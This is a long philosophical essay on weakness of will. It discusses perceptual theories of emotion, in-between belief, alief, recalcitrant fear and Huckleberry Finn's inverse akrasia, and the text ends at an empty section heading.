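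An action can be intelligible without being inevitable, and a braver passenger might have felt the same fear and still flown. Tappolet says that more intense fear generally brings stronger motivation, so the flight may have looked more dangerous to the traveller than to the passenger. If it looked equally dangerous to both, something else must explain the difference, perhaps how practised each was at resisting fear. In *Autonomy and the Emotions* (2006), Tappolet doubts that an agoraphobic who misses an appointment is to blame if he was not free to keep it. If the traveller was likewise unable to resist her fear, she was not akratic.

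If emotions are what make akratic actions intelligible, then akratic actions without emotion are mysterious. Tappolet accepts this, calling such "cool" akrasia puzzling and saying that it is not clear whether it exists. Austin's second helping of dessert and Davidson's man who gets out of bed to brush his teeth both look like examples.

A perceptual theorist could look for milder emotions in these cases. Tappolet notes elsewhere that emotions need not be intense, citing quiet contentment over a meal with a friend. Austin may have felt something like that as he reached for the dish, and the man in bed may have felt slightly guilty about his teeth. But if getting up is the only evidence of his guilt, the theorist is inventing an emotion to fit the action, much as judgement theorists invented a verdict.

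### Desire as an appearance of the good

Austin did want the ice cream. Dennis Stampe, Graham Oddie and Sergio Tenenbaum have each defended a theory of desire on which wanting something consists in its appearing good to the person who wants it.

Quinn's man with the radios shows why someone might want such a theory. On a common view, a desire is just a disposition to bring something about. The man is disposed to turn on radios, but this gives him no reason to turn one on. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who claims to want a saucer of mud but can't say what would be good about having it. She thought it made no sense to say that he wanted it. A desire apparently makes sense of an action only if the person sees what they desire as good in some way.

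If wanting something is seeing it as good, then seeing it as good cannot just be judging it good. Someone with no appetite may judge that a meal would be delicious and not want it. Stampe argued in 1987 that wanting something differs from believing it good, much as a line looking longer differs from believing that it is longer. On this view, Austin's diner is like someone looking at the illusion. The second segment of ice cream looks worth taking to him, yet he judges that he ought to leave it, without contradicting himself.

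Oddie treats desires as experiences of value and allows that a thing's value, like its size, can look different from different positions. On this view, the woman who spent her concert money on a dinner can want the dinner more because its value looks larger to her, while still judging that the concert is worth more than twice as much. Socrates thought that once the dinner looked larger, she must also judge it better. On Oddie's view, she is akratic if she buys the dinner, and Socrates' explanation of why it tempts her still holds.

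Tenenbaum holds that something a person wants appears good to her from some point of view, and that when she acts on the desire, she treats the thing as good without qualification. Treating it this way resembles making Davidson's unconditional judgement, and Bratman's Sam, who denies that drinking is best while he drinks, is a problem for both views.

Döring is wary of combining desires with perceptions. Perceptions aim to fit the world, whereas desires aim to change the world to fit them, and philosophers define these aims so that they exclude each other. A defender can answer that they exclude each other only when they concern the same thing. Austin's desire aims at his eating the ice cream, whereas the accompanying appearance that eating it would be good is correct or incorrect whatever he does.

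The theory works best for cool cases like Austin's, because there are signs that he wants the ice cream apart from his taking it. His eyes may keep returning to the dish, and he would be disappointed if another diner reached it first. Davidson's man is harder to explain. If the thought of his teeth nagged at him as he lay there, and he felt settled once he had brushed them, then getting up did look good to him in a small way. But suppose nothing nagged at him and he wearily got up anyway. One can still say he wanted to get up, since he did it on purpose. In that sense of "want", however, everyone wants to do whatever they do intentionally, and saying that getting up appeared good to him no longer helps explain why he did.

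## The view that the agent does not fully hold the value

The akratic person may only partly hold the value she acts against, whereas each account so far assumes that she holds it and that something else keeps her from acting on it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) offers himself as an example. He says that he values family over work, and being a good father seems to him vastly more important than writing another essay. Yet he leaves for work early and comes home late, his mind wanders to philosophy on family holidays, and his rising prestige elates him more than his son's successes at school do. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, the best answer he can find is "kind of".

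### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to do, think and feel a range of things. Gilbert Ryle's example was the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. A man who believes this will say so without hesitation, but he will also skate warily, dwell on possible disasters and warn the other skaters. A missing disposition sometimes has an excuse. If the man gives no warning because he would enjoy watching the others fall in, he still believes that the ice is thin. But not every missing disposition can be excused, or one could credit anybody with any belief. Some people have only some of the dispositions, without an excuse for lacking the rest, and Schwitzgebel describes them as in between believing and not believing.

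He compares them to his computer, which is reliable except just after a print job. He could tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that the computer is stable, and tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. To describe the computer fully, he would have to say when it crashes.

His main case is Juliet, an imaginary white philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence critically, finds the case for equality compelling, and argues for it sincerely and vehemently. But on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more from a black student, although her black students make such comments as often as the others do. Her bias affects her grading, and when she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know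 all this about herself and want to change.

If someone wants to know which side Juliet, an imaginary teacher, will take in a debate, it is fair to say that she believes the races are equally intelligent, but if one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, it is fair to say that she doesn't. Anthropologists describe real people like her. McKearney and Evans, in *Against Better Judgment*, mention members of a low-ranking caste in Nepal who believe that caste discrimination is always wrong, yet practise it against the caste closest to them.

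On this account, Juliet does not fully believe either that the races are equally intelligent or that they are not, so she does not contradict herself. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody could fully believe both, since the dispositions that make up the two beliefs conflict. Juliet also differs from someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines, because she actually judges particular students and applicants to be less able. David Hunter would say that she has the racist belief and repudiates it, as a smoker may repudiate his craving. Schwitzgebel feels the appeal of this view, because her everyday reactions matter most to her students, but he rejects it because it ignores how she reasons when she reflects.

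Schwitzgebel doubts that every case of weakness of will fits his description. The fit depends on how many situations bring out the contrary responses and how varied those responses are. If the traveller rings her father often, took a train to see him last spring and fails only when she has to fly, her lapse is narrow. The description fits her better if she also ignores his calls, feels relieved when a visit falls through, and privately thinks her sister foolish for taking time off to see him. Even then, as she cancelled, she might sincerely have judged that she ought to go. Schwitzgebel distinguishes such a judgement, which happens at a particular moment, from a belief. She could therefore be akratic while only half believing what she judged.

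Her main fault would then be long neglect, with the cancelled flight as one symptom. Schwitzgebel observes that when he hears that his department has a new chair, his habits mostly adjust at once, but people have to work to bring their reactions into line with their judgements about what matters in life. He worries that if sincere judgement were enough for belief, people like Juliet could too easily regard themselves as free of racism. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* similarly recommends a demanding notion of belief because it encourages self-examination. These are good reasons to care about the whole pattern of someone's reactions, but one could do so and still use "belief" for the sincere judgement.

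Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that believing involves thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour, which is why a hypocrite differs from Juliet. The hypocrite says the right things in company, but he doesn't think them in private, and blatant racism doesn't shock him as it shocks her. This difference comes in degrees, though, so some people will be partly hypocritical.

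Juliet has parts of two patterns of dispositions at once, whereas someone who has changed her mind has exchanged one pattern for another. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends a rival view, that a person's confidence may vary sharply with context. For example, a man who professes that death is not bad may lose confidence in this when he is about to die. On this view, much apparent akrasia is a change of mind, as in Nussbaum's idea of alternating judgements. Schwitzgebel replies that Juliet could undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion, and so have the biased reaction and the egalitarian judgement at the same moment.

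### Alief

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim over a drop of thousands of feet. One visitor clutched a guard's arm and did not dare move towards the middle. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) argues that people who walk out have no doubt that the glass will hold, since nobody would willingly step onto it otherwise. But the sight of the drop also sets off fear and a readiness to retreat. Gendler calls this cluster of associations an alief. The visitor believes that the walkway is safe, but she alieves something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

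Gendler considers whether such people might instead be uncertain or forgetful. She imagines her child in danger on the far side of a chasm spanned by a glass bridge. She would cross, certain that the bridge would hold, but she would still hesitate. She also recalls borrowing cash from a friend after leaving her wallet at home. As she thanked him and explained that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it to put the money away.

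An alief resembles the appearances that perceptual theorists describe, but it does not require anything to seem true. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles and then labelled the bottles themselves. One label read "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened with sugar from the second bottle. The effect was weaker than in an earlier experiment in which the label read "sodium cyanide". Gendler thinks the word "cyanide" was enough to trigger the alief.

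Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that a person who trembles on the glass floor still believes it is solid. He says her reactions depart from that belief only in a narrow way. They disagree about people like Juliet. Gendler thinks Juliet's egalitarian belief is complete and her biased reactions come from aliefs, which change with habit, whereas beliefs respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel finds this division too neat. Automatic responses can follow evidence too, since he may start walking the right way without thinking as soon as he starts parking somewhere new. He also suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up their belief in racial equality even if good evidence against it appeared. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, also opposes the view that people like Juliet believe what they say, but grants that one argument for it looks compelling at first. The argument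 is that beliefs are intelligent states, and perhaps only states involved in speech and conscious thought are intelligent enough to count.

Alief explains the traveller's trembling better than it explains her cancelling. The visitors on the Skywalk tremble but keep walking, because the alief competes with their intention without overriding it. To cancel, the traveller finds a website and reads the refund terms, actions that the thought of a plane would hardly trigger automatically. Gendler could say that the traveller cancelled to end the anxiety the alief caused, but this, like the perceptual theory, explains only her motive.

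Gendler can distinguish the akratic person from the hypocrite more sharply than Schwitzgebel can. To find out what people believe, she would ask them, see how they bet, and see what they infer. A hypocrite gives the right answer but would not bet on it, and a person who has changed her mind gives a different answer. These tests work well for a belief about the safety of a walkway but less well for a value, because it is hard to see how the traveller could bet on the claim that she ought to visit her father, except by doing things like buying the ticket and boarding the plane.

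### Reading values off choices

McKearney and Evans also mention a man in the Ecuadorian Amazon who declares drinking immoral and hosts a drinking party for the whole village the next day. He may be akratic or a hypocrite, or he may have changed his mind overnight.

Revealed preference theory, from economics, makes this decision unnecessary. In this theory, saying that someone prefers one thing to another just means that she would choose it when both are available. Paul Samuelson developed it because he thought that utility, which nobody seemed able to measure, was a shaky foundation for economics. The theory defines only "preference" as economists use the word, not what anyone values. But *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* notes that economists commonly use the satisfaction of preferences as their main standard for judging outcomes. Someone who accepts both the definition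 and the standard will conclude that the traveller got what she valued most when she cancelled, which leaves no room for akrasia, much as Socrates's view did.

The theory is right that saying one holds a value is weak evidence of holding it, and Schwitzgebel's wife had good reason to look at how he spent his time. But Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the theory "completely untenable". One problem is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If the traveller had stayed at home because she wrongly thought the flight was full, her choice would not show that she preferred to stay. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as whether a parent recovers.

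Precautions cause a further difficulty. Suppose that on Monday the traveller can pay £20 to give up her right to a refund, which should be enough to stop her cancelling on Friday. If she knows that her preferences will stay the same, she has no reason to pay. Either she prefers going, and will go anyway, or she prefers staying, and does not want to tie herself to the flight. So if she pays, she must expect, or at least fear, that her preference will change. Now suppose she pays and still cancels. An economist could record that she preferred going on Monday and staying on Friday, but he would record the same of someone who had changed her mind. To tell the two apart, he would have to ask what she judged best as she cancelled, and the theory was meant to make that question unnecessary.

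### Valuing and wanting

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) separates what a person values from what moves her. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even a slight value that other considerations outweigh. In other cases, a person values what she wants but wants it more than she thinks it deserves.

Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person, in a cool moment and without self-deception, would say define a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, these values produce her verdict about what to do. They must also have some influence on her conduct, because valuing a thing partly consists in wanting it. If a supposed value never inclined her to act when the occasion arose, that would be evidence that she did not hold it. But hunger, fear and anger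 arise regardless of what she thinks is good, so what moves her can differ from what she values.

The hypocrite would not describe his professed value in this way if he were honest, and it does not motivate him when nobody is watching. Someone who has changed her mind is harder to classify, because a desire can affect a person's evaluations while it lasts. The woman who spent her concert money on a dinner changed her opinion for a while, but her values may not have changed. Watson admits that such cases make a person's values hard to identify.

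On Watson's account, the traveller can fully value seeing her father and still stay at home, because her fear does not depend on what she values. This seems right for a single lapse. But on the same account she could fully value seeing him even if she visited only once in ten years, and it would be odd to say that she held that value as firmly as someone who visited every month.

### Regret, effort and precautions

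The traveller's regret does not prove that she valued the visit, because guilt can come from upbringing alone. Watson describes a person who learned to think that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, although she sees no justification for continuing her marriage. If she leaves and feels guilty, her guilt reflects what she was taught rather than what she now values. Regret can also come from a later change of mind. The traveller's regret is better evidence if she feels it as she cancels and still endorses it when she is calm. It also has to be about her father, since a hypocrite may feel regret too, but mainly about being found out.

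Effort is harder to fake, at least in private. Juliet sometimes tries to interpret black students' comments especially generously. This suggests that equality matters to her, since it takes constant attention and nobody else may notice. But her efforts sometimes turn into condescension, which reflects the assumption she is trying to overcome. The same behaviour can be evidence both that she holds the value and that she does not hold it fully.

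Watson says that someone whose desire has swayed her judgement is likely to regret it when she is calm, and to think she should guard against such desires. If the traveller asks a friend to fly with her and hold the tickets, she is acting on that thought before she becomes afraid. Someone who had changed her mind would ask for the tickets back. A hypocrite might make the same arrangement to impress his family, but he would be pleased if the airline cancelled the flight.

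Even so, a precaution shows only that a person wants one of her desires to prevail. Harry Frankfurt thought that wanting a particular desire to move her could make that desire more truly her own. Watson objects that this want is just another desire, and she may not care whether it prevails. A man might take elaborate steps to catch a flight only because he hates wasting money on tickets. His precautions would not show whether he valued the person he was going to see.

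For Schwitzgebel, being disposed to feel regret, make an effort and take precautions is part of having a belief, not just a sign of it. The more of these dispositions the traveller shows, the less plausible it is that she only half holds the value. Suppose she cries after cancelling, books another flight that evening and asks her sister to come with her, then cancels again on the morning they are due to leave. People who knew her would not doubt that she cared about seeing her father, but they still would not know why she stayed at home.

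## Whether acting against one's judgement is always irrational, and why

Most people would call the traveller irrational for cancelling a flight she thinks she ought to take. Many would also call her irrational for lying awake the night before, dreading a plane she believes is safe. On the perceptual view, however, her dread is a way of seeing the flight as dangerous, and nobody is irrational merely because of how something looks to them. Defenders of that view therefore have to say where her irrationality begins, or deny that her dread is irrational.

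### Why fear seems worse than an illusion

Bennett Helm pressed this difficulty in 2001. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who has judged that it is straight, and she has made no mistake in reasoning. It would be silly to tell someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines to either stop seeing them as unequal or change her mind about their length. But when a woman fears a dog she judges harmless, it seems sensible to tell her to either stop being afraid or reconsider whether it is harmless.

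Majeed, in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, describes the resulting dilemma. Treating fear as a judgement of danger seems too harsh, because it means the frightened woman contradicts herself, but treating it as only an appearance seems too lenient, because it means she has done nothing wrong. Helm's own solution is to treat emotion as a special, passive kind of assent. Someone who fears a growling dog is committed to other attitudes, such as relief when it goes away and a desire not to be bitten, and together these amount to valuing her safety.

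Grzankowski objects that no other familiar attitude behaves like this. Belief and assertion conflict too sharply with a contrary judgement, while hope, desire and supposition do not conflict with it in the required way. The traveller's fear belongs to a pattern of the sort Helm describes, since she would be relieved if the airline cancelled the flight. But her relief would fit her belief that the flight is safe no better than her fear does. The pattern therefore adds a second misplaced emotion without explaining what is wrong with either.

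### Faults in the fear itself

Tappolet agrees that recalcitrant fear is irrational in a way that an illusion isn't. Her reason is that people can reshape their emotional dispositions over the years, whereas nobody can learn to see the Müller-Lyer lines as equal. Even fears that look innate depend partly on learning. Young rhesus monkeys, for example, come to fear snakes only after seeing other monkeys react fearfully to snakes. On Tappolet's account, calling a fear irrational means that something is wrong with the disposition behind it and that the person ought to do something about it.

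The traveller could not switch off her fear on the morning of the flight, but she may have had ten years since a rough landing to take a course for nervous flyers. Suppose she took three courses and none helped. If people ought to do only what they can, as Tappolet's account assumes, there may be nothing more she ought to do, and her fear is then no more open to criticism than an illusion. This seems right about blame but less right about rationality, because her fear conflicts with her judgement as much after the third course as it did before the first.

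Grzankowski makes a similar complaint. Someone who notices that her emotions work badly and does nothing about it may be lazy, but she isn't inconsistent. Tappolet's account is also wrong about what to do when the judgement is at fault, since a person who rightly fears a dangerous dog she judges safe does not need to retrain her fear. Some conflicts are too brief to involve a bad disposition. Grzankowski imagines a walker who turns a corner, is startled by a brightly coloured snake, and then recognises it as a harmless species that mimics a venomous one. For a moment she fears what she judges harmless, though jumping back from bright snakes is a good habit.

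According to Michael Brady, fear prepares a person to escape, keeps her on the lookout for threats, and inclines her to accept that she is in danger. Brady thinks that if she has already judged that she is safe, she is irrational in two ways, which Armitage sets out. She wastes attention and energy, like someone "preparing for a race that we see no need to run". She is also inclined, for no good reason, to accept a view she has already rejected. Brady thinks an illusion about the lengths of lines is different, because people who have measured the lines do not usually feel driven to keep checking them.

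This describes the traveller well as she opens the weather forecast for the fourth time. But Brady thinks that the inclination is enough to make her irrational, even if she resists it. Armitage points out that a person watching a campfire may feel a brief urge to put a hand in the flames, and is not irrational if they don't act on it. A passenger who feels inclined to believe that the plane is going down, but refuses to believe it and goes back to her book, seems to deserve credit. Grzankowski adds that people are also inclined to believe that the Müller-Lyer lines are unequal.

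Brady could reply that fear captures people's attention in a way that the lines do not. Tappolet doubts that emotions in general do this. A disgusted person looks away, and a bored person's mind wanders from a film that she may judge excellent. Their emotions can conflict with their judgements without leading them to check anything pointlessly.

Grzankowski's proposal relies on the norms for fear and judgement, not on inclination or attention. Fear is fitting only if its object is dangerous, and a judgement is correct only if it is true. The traveller fears the flight and judges that it is not dangerous. If it is dangerous, her judgement is false, and if it isn't, her fear is unfitting. She is therefore guaranteed to violate a norm, and Grzankowski holds that this is what is wrong with the combination. The proposal also explains why someone's fear of a dog conflicts with their judgement that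 it is harmless, but not with their judgement that it has not wronged them. The second judgement would conflict with anger.

Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines also has two states that cannot both be accurate. Grzankowski replies that perceptions are not subject to norms of fit. An optometrist who finds that a man is long-sighted has discovered that his eyes work badly, not that his way of seeing is inappropriate. Grzankowski concludes that emotions cannot literally be perceptions, though the two may be alike in other respects. Tappolet could accept this with little change to her view, since she does not insist on the word "perception".

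However, it is not always a fault to be in a position where one of your beliefs or attitudes must be wrong. Pendoley's careful author, who thinks that her own book must contain a mistake, is bound to believe something false, yet she seems reasonable. Grzankowski could answer that her risk of error is spread over hundreds of beliefs, whereas the traveller has only one fear and one judgement, one of which must be wrong. That difference is real, but it means that the guarantee of error alone does not explain what is wrong with the traveller.

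The proposal also explains less about akrasia than about emotion. The traveller's fear does not conflict with her judgement that she ought to go, so under this norm a frightened passenger who flies anyway has the same fault as the traveller who cancels.

Grzankowski extends the idea to desire with the example of someone who wants to sell a first edition of *Crime and Punishment* page by page but believes that this would not be desirable. If desires are fitting only when their objects are desirable, either that person's desire is unfitting or their belief is false. But Austin may think only that it would be better to leave a second segment of dessert, without thinking it undesirable, so his desire can be fitting and his judgement true. If he is irrational, it must be because he takes the dessert.

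### Faults in what the fear leads to

Döring argues in *What's Wrong With Recalcitrant Emotions?* (2015) that merely having a recalcitrant emotion violates no requirement of rationality. She takes these to be requirements of coherence, and she sees nothing incoherent in an emotion that diverges from a judgement. People become incoherent only if they let the emotion influence their reasoning or actions. If the traveller concludes from her fear that the plane is dangerous, she holds contradictory judgements. If she cancels while judging that she ought to go, she violates the enkratic requirement.

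Döring adds that requiring emotions and judgements always to agree would even be counterproductive. An emotion that always followed a person's judgement could never alert her to a mistake in it.

Döring still has to explain why so many people call the fear itself irrational. According to Majeed, she suggests that recalcitrant emotions interfere with "the reasoned pursuit of our goals". Fear may well stop a passenger from working, but a migraine would interfere just as much, and nobody calls a migraine irrational. Döring could give a better explanation by borrowing from Grzankowski. When people call a fear irrational, they may mean only that it does not fit its object, which is a criticism of the fear and not necessarily of the person who feels it.

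Armitage agrees with Döring that the problem arises when an emotion influences reasoning, but doubts that the reasoning always involves contradictory judgements. A nervous passenger may work out the quickest route to the emergency exit without judging that she is in danger. Instead, she *accepts* that she is in danger, which means she treats it as true when deciding what to do.

People can sensibly accept things they do not believe. A lawyer accepts her client's innocence because she has to defend him. A man planning building work accepts that every contractor will charge the highest price they quoted, because he cannot afford to run out of money halfway. But accepting is something a person does, so she needs a reason for it. Schopenhauer is supposed to have insisted on sitting near the door in case of fire, and on Armitage's view he was irrational if he had no reason to treat a fire as likely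 enough to matter. Likewise, a person who plans out of recalcitrant fear has no evidence of danger and, since she believes she is safe, no practical reason to prepare for it.

The emergency exit is a poor example. Airlines ask every passenger to find the nearest one, and a calm person who does so is not irrational. Even a tiny risk of a terrible accident can justify a precaution that requires no sacrifice. Armitage's account applies better to precautions that require a large one. The traveller gives up what may be her last chance to see her father, and to justify that she would have to treat the flight as far more dangerous than it seems from the accident figures.

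But perhaps she reads the refund terms because planning an escape calms her down, and not because she is treating the trip as dangerous. Armitage considers a dinner guest who knows that his host's dog is harmless, but enjoys the evening more if he works out how to avoid it. Armitage concedes that the guest has a practical reason for his reasoning, and says that the reasoning therefore no longer comes purely from his fear. If so, a traveller who cancels only to be rid of her dread need not accept anything without a reason. She is still akratic, because she judged that getting rid of the dread was not worth missing her father. Armitage has found a real fault in much anxious planning, but a person can be akratic without having that fault.

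### Whether a theory has to explain this

Majeed doubts that philosophers should choose a theory of emotion by how well it explains the irrationality of fears like the traveller's. Greenspan first used such cases against the judgement theory alone, and philosophers later turned them into a test for every theory. The test relies on an intuition that something is wrong with the frightened person. Majeed thinks this intuition is too coarse to decide between theories, because the frightened person might be violating any of several norms.

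Majeed takes two of these norms from Döring, the ban on contradictory judgements and the enkratic requirement. Three more come from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa: an emotion should represent its object correctly, fulfil its function, which for de Sousa is to direct attention to what matters, and fit the sort of situation in which people learn to have it. One can apply each norm from outside or from the person's own point of view, and the verdicts may differ. A man on safari who mistakes a wild lion for a tame one may think his fear of it silly, although the fear directs his attention to a real danger.

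The traveller's fear misrepresents the flight and draws her attention to the wrong things, as she would admit. But if fear is not a judgement, she has not necessarily contradicted herself. Her fear may even suit the kind of situation in which she learned it, if this plane is likely to shake as the last one did. It seems premature to ask only how irrational she is and then reject theories for making her a little more or less so.

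If philosophers cannot settle which norms matter, which Majeed leaves open, they could stop requiring every theory to explain why recalcitrant emotions are irrational. Majeed argues that they could still reject the judgement theory, because it attributes contradictory judgements to everyone who has a recalcitrant emotion.

This greatly weakens Helm's objection, because a perceptual theorist doesn't have to explain a difference that nobody has described precisely. It does less to defend the traveller's decision to cancel. She judged that she ought to go but did not intend to, and these attitudes fit together badly whatever fear turns out to be.

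### Recalcitrant emotions as responses to inferior reasons

Tappolet takes the usual approach of using emotions to make sense of akratic actions. Hagit Benbaji argues in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* that we should instead use akratic actions to make sense of emotions. Suppose Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child, fears Fido, a puppy she knows to be harmless. According to Benbaji, comparing her fear to the Müller-Lyer lines is misleading because emotions respond to reasons. A recalcitrant emotion like Jane's responds to an inferior reason, just as an akratic drinker responds to the pleasure of the wine despite thinking she has better reasons to abstain. The emotion can therefore be irrational without involving a contradiction.

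This fits the traveller. Planes do occasionally crash, which is some reason to be afraid, and she has judged that their overall record is a much better reason not to be. It fits Jane less well, because if Fido really cannot hurt her, it is hard to find even a weaker reason to fear him. The childhood bite explains her fear, but it is not a reason to fear a different dog that she knows to be harmless.

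Naar's *Emotions and the Action Analogy* (2023) examines how far emotions can be compared to actions. Both can be appropriate or inappropriate, and people can have reasons for both. The danger that makes fear appropriate can also make running away appropriate. On this view, danger calls for fear as it calls for flight, and is not mainly something that fear reveals.

But Naar finds it hard to maintain that emotions are actions. A man brushing his teeth out of habit can stop when he decides to, but an angry man did not choose to become angry and can usually calm himself only indirectly. Benbaji's comparison is therefore weakest on control, which matters if we want to blame people for what they feel.

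The comparison also leaves akrasia unexplained. Benbaji aims to show that irrational emotions are possible, and for that it is enough that akrasia happens. But saying that the traveller responded to an inferior reason only describes what she did. Davidson had already said that she had a reason to stay at home but no reason for letting it prevail. It would also be circular to explain her cancellation by her fear, and then explain how her fear can be irrational by comparing it with akratic actions like her cancellation.

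Benbaji's account does help with a different question, whether the reasons behind an akratic action are in fact inferior. The person who acts judges them to be, but she may have ranked them wrongly.

### Huckleberry Finn

*Emotional Recalcitrance*, a call for papers from the philosophy journal *Synthese* (deadline January 2027), invites papers on why people assume that recalcitrant emotions are unsound, when they might track the truth better than beliefs do. Armitage mentions a dog lover who naively thinks that no dog is dangerous, yet fears a rottweiler with a record of viciousness. Armitage sets such cases aside because the mistake is in the belief. Inverse akrasia, in which a person acts rightly against a mistaken judgement, is similar.

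The standard example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Jim expects to be free soon and talks about buying his wife, then working with her to buy their two children. If the children's owner refused to sell, he would have an abolitionist steal them. This shocks Huck, who has grown up thinking of slaves as property. He feels that he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He judges that he ought to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do so. As he paddles away, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has.

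Two armed men looking for runaway slaves stop Huck's canoe and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, but after a moment he says that the man is white. He blames himself for not having "the spunk of a rabbit". He then lets the men believe that there is smallpox on the raft, so that they keep away. He could probably have told the truth, because a boy acting under a compulsion would be unlikely to deceive them so cleverly. He has not changed his mind either, because he still thinks he has done wrong when they leave.

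Jonathan Bennett made the case famous among philosophers in 1974. He described it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy wins. On his reading, all the reasons Huck can put into words favour turning Jim in, and he has only a feeling against it. Bennett contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who urged his men to act on monstrous principles despite any pity they felt. Bennett concluded that people should sometimes revise their principles in light of their sympathies, though he did not think sympathy was always right.

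Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck acts for a good moral reason, not just on a kind impulse, though he doesn't recognise it as a good moral reason. Huck has spent weeks talking with Jim and has seen him hope, worry and miss his family. On Arpaly's account, he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he has never drawn that conclusion, and what he has noticed makes him reluctant to betray Jim when he gets the chance.

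She makes a related point with the example of Emily, who believes that she ought to finish her graduate degree in chemistry. Emily grows restless and bored, and leaves the programme against her own judgement. She would have been miserable if she had stayed, which is a good reason to leave, and her boredom was a response to that reason whether or not she thought of it that way.

The perceptual view fits Arpaly's reading well. Betraying Jim appears terrible to Huck, and this appearance can be accurate even though it conflicts with his judgement, like the dog lover's fear of the rottweiler. The view doesn't require Huck to have a hidden judgement that protecting Jim is right, which he would sincerely deny. It also explains how he could learn something about Jim by living beside him, without an argument. Moss's account of Aristotle fits Huck less well, because the akratic person she describes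 loses the use of their knowledge and then gives in to a false appearance. The appearance Huck acts on is true, and he had no correct judgement to lose.

However, an appearance is not trustworthy just because it conflicts with a judgement. Juliet, the professor to whom black students never look bright, has the right judgement and the wrong reaction. She and Huck might be unable to tell by introspection which of them was seeing correctly. The difference is that Huck's reaction developed through long and close acquaintance with Jim, whereas Juliet's reactions have persisted despite what her students say in class every week.

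Huck would also deserve less credit if he had lied only because the men's guns frightened him. He would still have acted rightly against his judgement, but not because of anything he had noticed about Jim. To praise him as Arpaly does, we need to suppose that he saw Jim accurately and lied for that reason.

### What incoherence costs him

Defenders of coherence can admire Huck and still think something is wrong with him, since he judges that he ought to turn Jim in but does not intend to. On the wide-scope reading of the enkratic requirement, he could have become coherent either by forming that intention or by giving up the judgement, so they don't have to say that he should have betrayed Jim. His experience of Jim gave him good grounds for giving up the judgement.

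One might object that this makes an obedient Huck, who hands Jim over, better than the real one in at least one respect. That implication may be harmless, though it sounds offensive. A burglar who plans carefully avoids a mistake that a careless one makes, but nobody thinks better of burglary because of it. Coherence can be a merit in someone's thinking and still matter far less than what happens to Jim.

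A more useful comparison is between Huck and a boy who protects Jim because he has worked out that nobody can own another person. This boy would know what to do the next time and could explain why to someone who disagreed. Twain's Huck cannot learn much from what he did, because he counts it as a failure. He reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, decides there is no use in learning to do right, and resolves from then on to do whatever comes handiest. In a different situation, that might mean giving Jim up.

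Those who doubt that coherence matters in itself can blame all this on Huck's false judgement, since he would not have been confused without it. But the obedient Huck has the same false judgement, and he might never have drawn that conclusion. Huck draws it because he acts against his judgement. This is good evidence that incoherence can do harm, but it does not show that incoherence would be a fault even if it did no harm, which is what Broome and his critics disagree about.

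Arpaly argues that a person can be more rational in acting against her judgement than in following it, even if she is not perfectly rational. Many defenders of coherence could agree. "Rational" can mean that a person's attitudes fit together, or that she responds well to the reasons she has. Huck does badly by the first standard but well by the second. The traveller does badly by both, because her attitudes conflict and her reasons favoured going. If rationality requires coherence, everyone who acts akratically violates that requirement, but following one's judgement is not always more rational.

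### From appearance to action

Most of the remaining disagreement depends on whether moving from an appearance to an action is something a person does and can be criticised for. The traveller does not choose how the flight looks to her. Her fear may still be open to criticism, since people criticise one another's beliefs, which nobody forms simply by deciding to. But if she is at fault for giving in to the fear, and not merely for having it, then giving in must be something she did.

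On one view, the appearance of danger compels the traveller to cancel. She knows what she is doing when she clicks the button, but she could not have resisted at that moment. We could then criticise her only for what she did or failed to do earlier, as Watson does when he blames weak-willed people for not developing ordinary self-control. On another view, she lets the appearance guide her when she could have refused. Döring suggests this when she writes of *allowing* an emotion to influence one's actions. If this is right, the comparison with illusions does not excuse the traveller. Similarly, a driver who knows that his wing mirror makes cars look further away than they are cannot blame the mirror if he pulls out because the car behind looks far off.

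Huck's case makes it harder to accept the first picture, in which appearances simply push people into acting. If that picture is right, the appearance of Jim's trust and friendship pushed Huck, and he was only lucky that it pushed him in the right direction. Anyone who gives him credit for protecting Jim has to hold that he himself acted on what he saw, even though he mistook this for cowardice. Huck chose his lie as carefully as the traveller read her refund terms, and neither of them looks more pushed than the other. So the difference between good and bad reasons doesn't seem to settle whether people act for themselves or are merely pushed.

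## What experiments on people show about judgement and appearance under temptation

If the traveller could report on her own mind as she cancels, that would help to decide between the views. Socrates would expect her to have changed her mind and to think, for a minute or two, that staying at home is better. Tappolet would expect her to go on judging that she ought to fly while the flight looks dangerous to her. A third possibility is that she cancels even though neither her judgement nor how the flight looks to her has changed since the night before. Psychologists can't easily study people at such moments, but they have studied people choosing between rewards, children waiting for treats, and frightened people standing on balconies and beside spiders.

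### Preferences that reverse

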